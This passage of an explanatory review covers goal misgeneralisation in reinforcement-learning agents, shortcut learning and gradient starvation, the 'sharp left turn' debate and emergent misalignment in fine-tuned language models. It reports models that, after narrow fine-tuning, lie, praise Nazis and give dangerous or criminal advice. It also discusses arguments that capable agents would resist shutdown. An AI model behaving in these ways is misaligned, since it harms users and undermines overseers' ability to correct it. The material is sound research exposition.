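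The critic had thus learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned to go right. In training, the wall stopped the character at the same place either way, so the difference never affected the reward. Langosco and colleagues add that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true value of every state. In that case, correcting the critic would not correct the actor's goal, which training also leaves undetermined.

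### A misleading partner and other cases

Experimenters set up all these failures deliberately, but Shah and colleagues report one that nobody had designed. It arose in an existing agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes. The agent gained reward for each correct sphere, lost reward for each wrong one, and could observe the rewards it had received. In training, a partner bot sometimes showed the correct order before disappearing, and the agent learned to follow the bot and remember the order.

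When Shah and colleagues introduced a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it around the obstacles as skilfully as ever while the penalties accumulated. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near one spot. Standing still or moving randomly would usually have earned a reward of 0 or 1, far more than the agent earned by following the wrong partner, so in this case competence made the failure worse. The penalties gave the agent enough information to stop following, but in training it had never met a partner that was wrong.

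An agent can also cause the shift itself, as the one that cleared its own forest did. In another of their simulations, the agent collected apples for reward while monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields that destroyed monsters on contact. One group of agents trained in 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present and shields were valuable. In 200-step episodes, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when they could have been collecting apples. Agents trained in 100-step episodes behaved almost identically to those trained in 200-step episodes. The behaviour of the agents trained in 25-step episodes was somewhere between always preferring shields to apples and preferring them only when monsters were around.

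The language-model cases are less clear. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of asking a user for two unknown values and then evaluating an expression such as x + y − 3. It also did well with one or three unknowns. When there were none, it still asked a question such as "What's 6?" before answering, although it had been instructed to give the answer once it had all the values.

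Shah and colleagues' other case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Perhaps it had seen mostly innocent questions in training and had learned to be informative whatever the question. But OpenAI had told the people rating the model's answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred harmful answers, in which case the fault was in the reward. Shah and colleagues do not say which explanation is right, and the model's answer alone is not enough to tell.

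### When "wrong goal" explains more than "wrong rule"

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation in a way that isn't limited to reinforcement learning. A model is capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief further training, would make it do the task well. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already achieves that goal without tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the model is capable of the intended task in the new conditions, but its behaviour there is consistent only with some other goal. The model doesn't have to represent that goal internally. This definition excludes an agent that couldn't be tuned to do the intended task in the new conditions, whereas the definition based on agents and devices might include it.

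The definition includes cases where describing a system as having a goal adds little to our ability to predict its behaviour. One example is an image classifier that learned to call an animal a wolf if there was snow in the picture and a husky otherwise. We can predict nothing more by saying that its goal is to detect snow than we can from the rule itself. Similarly, saying that Gopher has a goal of questioning the user lets us predict little more than the rule "ask something first" does.

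A goal explains more of an agent's behaviour when the agent must act differently each time to reach the same end. In CoinRun, for example, every new level needs a different series of jumps. A list of responses to every possible screen would be enormous, but "go right" predicts roughly where the agent will end up in new levels. The same is true of the agent that followed its partner along new routes.

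Even in these games, the evidence for a goal is sometimes mixed. The agent that collected keys was occasionally distracted by the pictures of keys in its inventory at the top of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them. This behaviour fits "move towards anything that looks like a key" better than a goal of holding as many keys as possible, because the agent would gain nothing by chasing keys it already had.

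The agent-and-device comparison does not remove the ambiguity, because its result depends on which devices it includes. The devices in the grid experiment could not observe their own location. If they could, some would head for a fixed square exactly as an agent does. The agent explanation might still come out as more probable, but only because the prior would be spread over so many devices that each would have very little probability.

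The network may also contain no separate goal. In *Orthogonality is expensive*, Beren Millidge argues against assuming that a learned system divides neatly into a model of the world, a set of objectives and a planner. Model-free reinforcement learning, the kind used in the Procgen experiments, trains a policy directly from reward, so a policy that is optimal for one reward may do very badly under another. The phrase "skills carry over and the goal does not" therefore describes an agent's behaviour, and doesn't imply that engineers could repair the agent by replacing one faulty component.

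### Whether behaviour identifies a single goal

If the goal explanation does apply, the next problem is to find out which goal it is. Langosco and colleagues use Bayes' rule:

η_agt(R | τ) ∝ p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

Observed behaviour supports a goal more strongly the more likely an agent pursuing that goal would be to behave that way. If two goals would lead to the same behaviour, observing it changes the plausibility of both by the same factor, so their relative plausibility remains the same as in the prior.

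In a small example from Shah and colleagues, an assistant has to learn how a traveller called Alice chooses flights. It has seen her make two choices, and each time she took the only non-stop flight, which left at night. It explains her choices by giving weights to cost, number of stops and night travel. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. The weights 1, −5 and 2, under which she enjoys paying more and flying at night, explain both choices just as well, because the strong dislike of stops decides each one. An assistant that settles on those weights will book expensive night flights when it can choose between several non-stop flights.

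Some ambiguities of this kind are harmless. For example, doubling all of Alice's weights changes none of her choices in any situation. An ambiguity is dangerous when the candidate goals would lead to different choices in situations the observer has not seen. The observer can rule out some candidates by testing the agent in new situations, as in the permeable wall test that distinguished "go right" from "go to the wall", but others will remain.

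An agent's behaviour can also leave it unclear whether its goal or one of its beliefs is wrong. An agent that sought the coin but assumed that coins are always on the right would also run to the end of the level. One could describe the agent with the misleading partner as seeking reward while falsely believing that its partner knew the way. The penalties were evidence against that belief, but the agent did not respond to them. Still, the two descriptions suggest different remedies, and a well-known argument about advanced AI depends on the difference between them.

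### The argument that competence generalises further than goals

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicts that an AI system will at some point become highly capable in fields far beyond its training, such as physics and bioengineering. He expects its alignment, meaning the match between its goals and those of its designers, to fail at the same time. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

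The argument starts from the claim that many different tasks teach the same general skills. Forming accurate beliefs and making good plans help with almost anything, so training doesn't have to be precise to produce these skills. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay from the company Goodfire AI, gives the example of a developer who wants a model to memorise weather data but accidentally trains it on Spanish Wikipedia instead. The model will do poorly on the weather data, but it will still know more than it did before.

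The next step in the argument is that the world corrects errors in these skills. Eliezer Yudkowsky writes, in a passage that Steven Byrnes quotes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, that "when you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions". The Goodfire essay describes a model that has falsely learned that logarithms nearly always begin with the digit 2. When the model designs a bridge, its calculations contradict one another or its code gives bad results, so it has a reason to look for the mistake, whatever its goal is.

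According to the argument, goals have no comparable check. Suppose a model has learned to be nice but also to make people depend on it. If it notices the second tendency, it will judge that tendency by the values it already has, and may approve. Soares says that learning systems are drawn towards general competence from many starting points, but that this leaves one parameter free, the system's goal. Many different goals fit the training data.

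The conclusion is that, as a system moves further from its training conditions, it will tend to correct faults in its skills but keep its wrong goal. Soares adds that competence can undermine good behaviour. An agent will achieve more of almost any goal if nobody switches the agent off, so a trained willingness to be shut down will conflict with its plans.

The game experiments illustrate this pattern, but they are poor evidence that it is typical. The experimenters chose shifts that left the required skills intact, such as moving a coin to a new place. Changing the contrast of the images damaged the skills. Shah and colleagues say that many of their examples were designed to show the failure and so give little information about how likely it is.

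The claim that reality corrects beliefs also holds only for beliefs that make a difference to what happens. For example, early case counts in an epidemic will not expose a wrong estimate of the recovery rate if the estimated growth rate is right. An agent with fixed parameters can correct its beliefs only if it can reason about what it observes, so the argument applies mainly to systems that reason or learn in use. Such a system still has its own reason to correct a false belief that begins to cause failures, whereas only other people may have a reason to correct a wrong goal that begins to cause harm.

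Part of the Goodfire essay's case concerns a fault in the reward rather than goal misgeneralisation. The essay argues that raters may reward flattery, so a sincere model would score worse in training than a flattering one.

### What a theorem about causal models adds

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, give the claim about competence a mathematical basis in a simple setting, where an agent makes a single decision and its payoff depends on that decision and the state of its environment. The agent's regret is the difference between the best average payoff available and the average payoff it gets. They prove that if an agent can keep its regret low under a sufficiently wide range of shifts, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment, which describes which variables influence which others and how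 strongly. The model becomes exact as the regret falls to zero.

So an agent can adapt well to all those changes only if it has learned something true about how its environment works. This holds whether its goal is good or bad, because two agents with opposite payoffs that depend on the same variables would need the same causal model.

The theorem does not show that agents will acquire the wrong goal, because regret is defined relative to a payoff function and the mathematics works equally well if that function is a proxy. It also assumes that the agent is robust and does not show that ordinary training will make it so. Finally, it excludes decisions that change the variables the payoff depends on, so it does not directly cover a game like CoinRun, where every move changes what the agent can do next.

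There may be a limit to how far skills carry over, because the causal model has to include only the variables that affect the payoff. By analogy, an agent that is robust at reaching the right-hand end of a level does not need to know about coins. It might therefore lack some of the knowledge that the intended task requires, and correcting its goal would not supply it.

### Replies to the argument

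Millidge argues the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). Judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about, he says, so the ability to judge should generalise further. As evidence, he notes that reward models, which score a system's outputs during training, are often small additions to a much larger model that supplies the general capabilities. Byrnes gives himself as an example: he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against anyone making one. If people can pass such preferences on to an AI, the preferences will already cover many things that neither they nor the AI can yet do.

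This is a good reason to expect that a capable system could predict what people would approve of, but a weaker reason to expect that those predictions will govern its actions. The CoinRun critic also shows that a learned evaluator can pick up a proxy when its training data contain one, although the critic was a small network with no information about the world beyond the game. A model trained on a wide range of text might be much less likely to make this mistake.

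Other replies challenge the comparison with evolution. Soares argues that natural selection shaped people to pass on their genes, yet they invented condoms once they could reason about reproduction. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace answer, in Byrnes's summary, that people still have children and have not gone extinct, so evolution's "goal" has survived fairly well. Quintin Pope attributes the sudden growth of human abilities to people's capacity to pass on ideas, which is far greater than that of other animals. Language models can already absorb human ideas on a large scale, so he expects no similar jump when they improve.

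Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but he thinks Pope leaves out an important part of human progress. People also judge which ideas make sense and build on those, which keeps creating situations in which their inborn drives have never operated before. He compares AI developers to an imaginary designer who gave people a taste for sugar in the Africa of 100,000 years ago and returned to find ice cream and Coca-Cola. The taste for sugar was the same, but it led to different behaviour in the world that people had made.

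A commenter on Byrnes's essay replies that developers can describe what they want from a language model in far more detail than such drives allow. Another suggests that goals stated in terms of learned concepts should survive new circumstances better than goals tied to simple sensations. Both points weaken the comparison with sugar, but neither shows that training a system on a detailed description will make it pursue what the description means.

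Byrnes thinks much depends on how closely people supervise the system. If they take part in each new discovery, their feedback on the options it opens up can keep pace with the shift. If the system learns alone for a long time, it will meet options and concepts that no one has given it feedback on. In an essay that discusses models from around the beginning of 2025, he judged that no publicly available model yet did this kind of open-ended learning to any significant degree, and he concluded that observing those models could not settle the dispute. Soares similarly does not count a model's correct answers to moral questions as evidence against his view. He acknowledges that, inconveniently, people who doubt the argument now are likely to keep doubting it until it is too late. For the same reason, its supporters have had few chances to discover that they are wrong.

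## What decides which goal or rule is learned

When several rules fit the training data equally well, the learner's inductive bias determines which one it learns. In the steering example, where the two inputs were equally strong, the rule it learned depended on the starting weights. In most real data, some features are stronger than others, and a learner tends to rely more on the stronger ones, whether or not its designers intended it to.

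### Stronger signals take a larger share

Suppose the sensor that tracks the car ahead uses a larger scale, so that x2 = 3·x1 throughout training. The correct command is still x1. The agent's output is (w1 + 3·w2)·x1 and its squared error is (w1 + 3·w2 − 1)²·x1². The slope of the error is 2(w1 + 3·w2 − 1)·x1² for w1 and three times that for w2, so every update changes w2 three times as much as w1. An agent that starts at (0, 0) therefore always has w2 = 3·w1. The error reaches zero when w1 + 9·w1 = 1, which gives the weights (0.1, 0.3).

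At the fork, the car ahead takes the other branch and x2 becomes −3·x1. The output is 0.1·x1 − 0.9·x1 = −0.8·x1, so the agent follows the other car, turning the wrong way at 80% of the correct sharpness. With equal signals and the same starting point, the agent would have driven straight on.

More generally, if x2 = k·x1 in training, the output after the flip is x1·(1 − k²)/(1 + k²). Dividing the second sensor's readings by nine changes k from 3 to 1/3, which changes the output at the fork from −0.8·x1 to +0.8·x1. This change of units reverses the agent's behaviour, even though the readings contain the same information and the agent can represent the same rules. A feature's salience, in this sense, is how strongly it affects the updates, which may differ from how important the feature seems to a person.

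The result also shows a preference for simplicity, if simple means having small weights. Of all the weights that fit the data, (0.1, 0.3) are the closest to the starting point. The intended weights (1, 0) fit just as well but are about three times as far from it.

### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that works on held-out data of the same kind as the training data but fails in different conditions. The paper uses the term shortcut learning to group unintended solutions that researchers had already described under several names. These include dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's unconscious signals.

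Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have used shape, position or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the objects appeared elsewhere. The network was fully connected, meaning that each unit had its own weight for every pixel. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a convolutional network would not have learned this shortcut, because it applies the same small filters across the whole image.

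The architecture is thus one source of inductive bias, along with the training data, the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and the optimisation procedure. Which rule counts as simple depends on all four. The position rule is harder to put into words than "stars have points", but that network learned it more easily.

A shortcut can also be elaborate. One system that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token in the image. It combined this with each hospital's pneumonia rate, and performed poorly on scans from new hospitals. Larger datasets often contain the same shortcuts, because cows, for instance, usually stand on grass in the added photographs too.

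In reinforcement learning, how often a goal is rewarded may also affect whether an agent learns it. An agent that rarely earns reward has few chances to learn which actions led to it. Langosco and colleagues think this may help explain why their agent collected keys it did not need. They did not vary reward frequency separately, so collecting keys may have been easier to learn for some other reason, such as the keys' appearance.

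### Gradient starvation

Learning one feature can also stop a network from learning others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this effect and showed that features found in most examples of a class slow the learning of rarer ones.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss function for classification, shows the cause most clearly. If a network gives the correct label a probability p, its loss is −log p, and the correction to its score for that label is proportional to 1 − p. This factor is 0.5 when the network is undecided between two labels. If the network then learns to recognise cows by the grass and p rises to 0.99, the factor falls to 0.01, so the cow's shape now receives only a fiftieth of the correction it would have received at the start. The shape is still present in every picture and still predicts the label, but there is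 almost no error left for it to reduce. Similarly, w1 stopped at 0.1 in the steering example, but would have reached 1 without the second input.

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, give a formal definition. Let s_i be the strength of feature i in the training data, and z_j* the trained network's response to feature j. Feature i starves feature j if

dz_j*/d(s_i²) < 0

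Strengthening one feature can weaken a network's final response to another. This has been proved for two features of unequal strength that occur in the same examples. The proof assumes a task with two classes and a network so wide that its output is almost a linear function of its parameters.

Their experiments suggest that the effect also occurs when those assumptions don't hold. They trained a small network to separate two curved groups of points, which required both the horizontal and vertical coordinates. When they moved the groups slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to some of the points. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard methods against overfitting did not change this.

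In a harder test, the network had to tell whether a handwritten digit was below five. The digits were red or green, and the colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of training examples but only 10% of test examples. Ordinary training gave 91.1% accuracy on the training images and 23.7% on the test images. A network that saw the same digits in grey reached 73.0% on the test. The maximum was 75%, because the experimenters had deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong. Pezeshki and colleagues added a penalty on very confident outputs, which leaves some error for other features to reduce, and test accuracy rose to 68.4%. This network had still learned the colour, and was right only 9.4% of the time when it saw colour alone, but it was less confident about colour, so the digit's shape could outweigh it.

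This supports the explanation, with two reservations. Colour, the wrong feature, predicted the training labels better than shape did, so the case involves a structural mismatch as well as starvation. The experimenters also used the test conditions to choose the strength of the penalty.

Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network can fit every example by learning to read the arrows. This is harmless in itself, but nothing in training then pushes the network to learn chess, although the book contains the information it would need. They add that starvation can be useful when the strong feature remains reliable, because ignoring weaker features protects the network against overfitting.

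### Colour against shape

Langosco and colleagues tested whether an agent would follow colour or shape when neither was tied to a position. They trained it to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then gave it mazes that contained a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to cross the line to reach the gem). The agent appeared to have learned to go to yellow things rather than to lines.

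In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) examined this result with more than 1,000 agents. They found that the comparison was not quite fair, because the game shrinks each picture before the agent receives it, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They therefore built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible, and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. Most still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred the line.

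Computers store an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a combination of red and green. An agent trained to find a yellow line can therefore detect it through either the red or the green channel, and nothing in training determines which it uses. On a black background, an agent that uses the green channel can detect a yellow gem but not a red line. Its apparent preference for yellow over lines arises partly because it cannot detect the red line.

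To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured whether each agent preferred a green or a red line, which indicates the channel it uses. The agents split roughly evenly, and this preference accounted for 56% of the variation in how often they chose the yellow gem over the red line, with the rest unexplained. One agent preferred green lines to red lines but red lines to yellow gems, which the channel alone cannot explain. Of 512 agents that had trained on a white line, only one reliably chose a white gem over a yellow line without losing any skill.

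More recently, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found the opposite preference. Agents trained on objects of various colours and shapes, and shape usually had more influence than colour on what they later pursued. But this depended on the shape. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, whereas one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. The studies used different networks, picture sizes, colours and shapes, so neither result establishes a general preference for colour or shape.

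### Goals that survive a second stage of training

Brown and Young studied whether an agent's training history predicts what it will do in new situations. They used small mazes, where they could vary the history systematically. The question matters for language models because developers train them in several stages, and further training on a narrow task can cause broadly harmful behaviour, known as emergent misalignment.

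An agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal object and lost 0.1 for each step that did not reach it. The goals combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring), and one agent trained on each of the 12 combinations. Copies of each agent then trained for a second stage on one of the eight red or black goals, adding 96 agents for a total of 108. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. Brown and Young later added agents whose training mazes also contained an object that gave no reward, bringing the total to 298.

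Each test maze contained two objects, and the agent's choice was recorded as the one it reached first. With one new colour and two new shapes, there were 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with each pair. Training had never required the agents to choose between such objects, so their choices could have been erratic.

The agents' choices were mostly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in an average of 89.7% of the remaining pairs across the full set of agents, excluding near-ties. However, a simple rule such as "approach whatever looks most like the training object" would also produce a stable ranking, and Geirhos and colleagues recommend preferring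 that kind of explanation whenever it is sufficient.

The rankings also reflected the agents' earlier training. An agent that trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, even though neither feature had earned a reward in the second stage.

Earlier learning could also inhibit new learning. An agent trained first on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to prefer red more strongly, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The first agent could already do well by approaching red things. In some such cases, the agent's reward did not drop at all when the goal changed. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. Once an animal has learned that a flash of light predicts food, it may fail to learn that a second, equally reliable signal also predicts food.

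Brown and Young note that their findings also fit loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn during long training. But a general decline should have affected the second goal regardless of the first. In their comparison, the new feature was valued much less when the two goals shared their other feature than when they shared none, which suggests that starvation is at least part of the cause.

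### Training as a series of projections

To predict such effects, Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, w, and simulates how training would change them. Each object is described by a list φ with one entry for each of the ten colours and shapes. An entry is 1 if the object has that feature and 0 if it doesn't. The object's value to the agent is v = φ·S·w, where the matrix S describes how salient each feature is and how much training on one feature affects another. If the object is the only one in the maze, the agent goes to it with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)).

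Training raises the quantity

J = p + τ·h(p), where h(p) = −p·log p − (1 − p)·log(1 − p)

The first term is the probability of reaching the goal. The second is largest when p is one half, and its weight τ prevents the model from predicting that agents become perfect. The gradient of J follows from the chain rule:

∂J/∂p = 1 + τ·log((1 − p)/p) = 1 − τ·v

∂p/∂v = p·(1 − p)

∂v/∂w = Sᵀφ

Multiplying these gives the update

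∇J = (1 − τ·v)·p·(1 − p)·Sᵀφ

Only the size of the update changes during a stage. Its direction is always Sᵀφ, and it shrinks to zero when v reaches 1/τ. If v_old is the goal's value at the start of the stage, the stage therefore ends at

w_new = w_old + Sᵀφ·(1/τ − v_old)/‖Sᵀφ‖²

All the points w that give the goal a value of 1/τ form a hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat surface in more than three dimensions. Since Sᵀφ is perpendicular to this hyperplane, training moves w to the nearest point on it, which is called a projection. A second stage projects the result onto the second goal's hyperplane. The steering agent's weights also moved by projection, from (0, 0) to the nearest weights that fitted its data. If an object has two features with saliences 1 and 3, and τ is 1, the formula gives the same weights, (0.1, 0.3).

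A simplified case shows how projection accounts for the experimental results. Suppose all features are equally salient and do not affect one another, w starts at zero, and 1/τ is 1. The values of the features after training are then as follows:

| Training goals | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
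| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the values of blue and diamond persist because the second stage never moves w in their direction. In the third row, the red cross starts the second stage with a value of 0.5 from its colour. Red and cross share the remaining half of the usual correction equally, so the cross ends with half the value it has after training on the red cross alone. The last two rows differ only in the order of training, which matters because the goals share a feature. Brown and Young observed the same pattern. Order had strong effects when the two goals shared a feature and none when they did not.

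In the third row, the red diamond ends with a value of 1.25 and the red cross with 1, so the simplified model also predicts that an agent that met both would usually choose the diamond, its old goal, over the cross, which it had just trained on.

When Brown and Young fitted the model to all their agents, the cross was the strongest feature, at 8.9. Next came plus and ring (both 6.1), blue (4.8), red (4.5), diamond (3.5) and black (1.6), which was also the colour of the maze walls. These values agree with the behaviour of the agents trained on only one goal, in which the cross outweighed red and red outweighed the diamond.

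### How much the order of training explains

Brown and Young compared the model with simpler versions of itself. The loss in the table measures how far the predicted frequencies are from the observed ones, and is zero for a perfect prediction. For the last column, they fitted each version only to agents trained in one stage and tested it on agents trained in two.

| Version | Loss on all agents | Loss on two-stage agents |
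|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Training on one feature cannot affect another | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Random guessing | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The full model has 57 parameters for all 298 agents. Even when fitted only to single-stage agents, it does far better than guessing on the others. It predicted the agent's favoured object in 87.7% of clear cases, or 79.0% when Brown and Young ignored episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Predictions based only on the last stage are much worse, so the earlier stage matters too.

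The order of the stages seems to matter much less. The best possible loss for any model that adds up separate values for each feature is 0.125. The full model covers 89% of the distance from random guessing to that limit, and the version that ignores order covers 88%. The choice of training goals may be one reason, since the simplified model predicts no effect of order in 56 of the 96 two-stage sequences without distracting objects. The goals share no feature in 48 of these and are identical in the other 8. Brown and Young also suggest that their model may not yet describe order effects correctly.

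Brown and Young tested one type of network and one learning algorithm on one kind of maze, with at most two stages. They also assumed that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, which suits objects built from a colour and a shape but may not suit more complicated goals. Each agent had a single random seed. Brown and Young argue that the many similar combinations of goals partly make up for this, which is probably true for averages over many agents. Conclusions about individual agents are less certain, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that changing the seed alone could reverse a preference.

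It is also uncertain how long the influence of salience lasts. Brown and Young cite research suggesting that salience and earlier goals might matter less after far longer training, whereas longer training did not help in Pezeshki and colleagues' experiment with two groups of points. Agents trained for much longer than 3 million steps per stage might therefore behave differently, but these experiments did not test that.

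## Language models after narrow training and in unfamiliar contexts

Developers first train a language model to predict text, using a very large collection of it, and then train the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They or their customers may also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. Fine-tuning on data with a narrow flaw can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Someone who fine-tunes a model on programming tasks usually expects its programming to change and its other behaviour to stay much the same. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, and *Nature* published their work in January 2026.

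### Insecure code and its controls

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that every answer in this dataset contained security flaws that the user had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. After the fine-tuning, the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

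Two control datasets used similar coding tasks. One had secure answers, and the other had answers with the same flaws as before, but the user asked for the flaws for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a course on security. Models trained on either control behaved normally in the standard tests. Since the flawed code was the same, Betley and colleagues suggested that the models' behaviour depended on the intention the code implied. Inserting flaws seems malicious when the user isn't told, but not when a teacher has asked for them.

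In the standard tests, a second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, above about 50 for coherence. The misalignment rate depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found 20% misaligned answers on eight selected questions but only 6% on 48 preregistered questions (reported in Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*).

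The effect also occurs with training data other than code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI generated 6,000 requests in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to them. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers from any of these fields made it broadly misaligned, whereas fine-tuning on correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than obvious ones.

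Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for inaccurate answers. The model received only scores for its own answers and never saw an example written by a malicious author, which suggests that it could easily become broadly misaligned from its existing state.

### How much the rate depends on the model

Studies of emergent misalignment use different models, datasets and questions, so their rates are hard to compare. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, therefore fine-tuned eight openly available models on the same 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They left out test questions from the field of the training data. If fine-tuning changes the rate of a behaviour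 from r to r′, they report the shift

Δ = (r′ − r)/(1 − r)

which is the share of the remaining room for deterioration that the fine-tuning used up. A rise from 50% to 75%, for example, gives a shift of 0.5.

| Model | Average shift | Shift in deception | Change in capability (points) | Change in coherent answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
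| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

The models' sizes do not explain their order. Part of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, since a model that knows less also gives more false answers. The result for Qwen3.8 may be due to the fine-tuning method, which did not adjust the main pathway that most of the model's layers use to combine words. Each combination of model and dataset had a single random seed, so small differences between models mean little. Still, models that Domingues and colleagues trained on good answers to the same prompts hardly changed, so most of the shift came from the wrong answers rather than from fine-tuning itself.

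The eight original questions indicated fairly well how large the overall change was, but not which behaviours had changed. Models fine-tuned on insecure code averaged 0% on them, although their discrimination measure shifted by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

The original experiment's control, which presented the flawed code as educational, does not always give the same result either. Nadaf fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-14B on both versions of the code. After training on the unexplained code, 1.8% to 5.2% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational code. A difference in the expected direction appeared only in the first training step, when the unexplained code raised the probability of misaligned answers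 about 7% more than the educational code did. The intention implied by the training data therefore seems to matter less, at least in smaller models, than the original experiment suggested.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

A variant of the steering example shows that narrow data do not determine how broadly a model learns a tendency. Suppose a model's tendency to give a harmful answer is g + c·n, where g is a general tendency, n is a tendency specific to the training context, and c, between 0 and 1, is how closely a question resembles that context. The fine-tuning data contain only questions with c = 1 and push the sum g + n towards 1. A purely narrow solution (g = 0, n = 1) and a purely general one (g = 1, n = 0) fit these data equally well. If g and n both start at 0 and respond equally to training, gradient descent ends at g = n = 0.5, so the model's harmful tendency is 0.5 even on questions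 with c = 0.

Real models have no such pair of numbers, but their training data also lack ordinary questions with good answers, so nothing in the data limits the general part of the change. The competing explanations differ over why that part is so large.

One explanation is that the model already contains a character who behaves this way. Wang and colleagues looked for such a character using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. Of 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on wrong answers. They then strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o and kept ten that caused the most misalignment there and also reduced it when suppressed in the fine-tuned models. The most effective feature, which they named the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally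 questionable characters.

On this account, the model learns many characters while predicting text. Some of them are more likely to give bad car advice, so strengthening such a character lowers the error when the model is trained on that advice. This also strengthens the character's opinions on other subjects, such as dictators and crime. Reasoning models trained on wrong answers sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. The account simplifies the findings, because different datasets activated different features and produced different patterns of misbehaviour, none of which matched a single feature.

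Nadaf tested whether the internal structure behind misaligned answers exists before fine-tuning. He gave the original 14-billion-parameter model identical answers after a description of the speaker as either reckless or careful, and recorded how its internal activity differed. The differences lay largely along the same few directions across four unrelated fields. When he removed those directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning on harmful data, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model's activity produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

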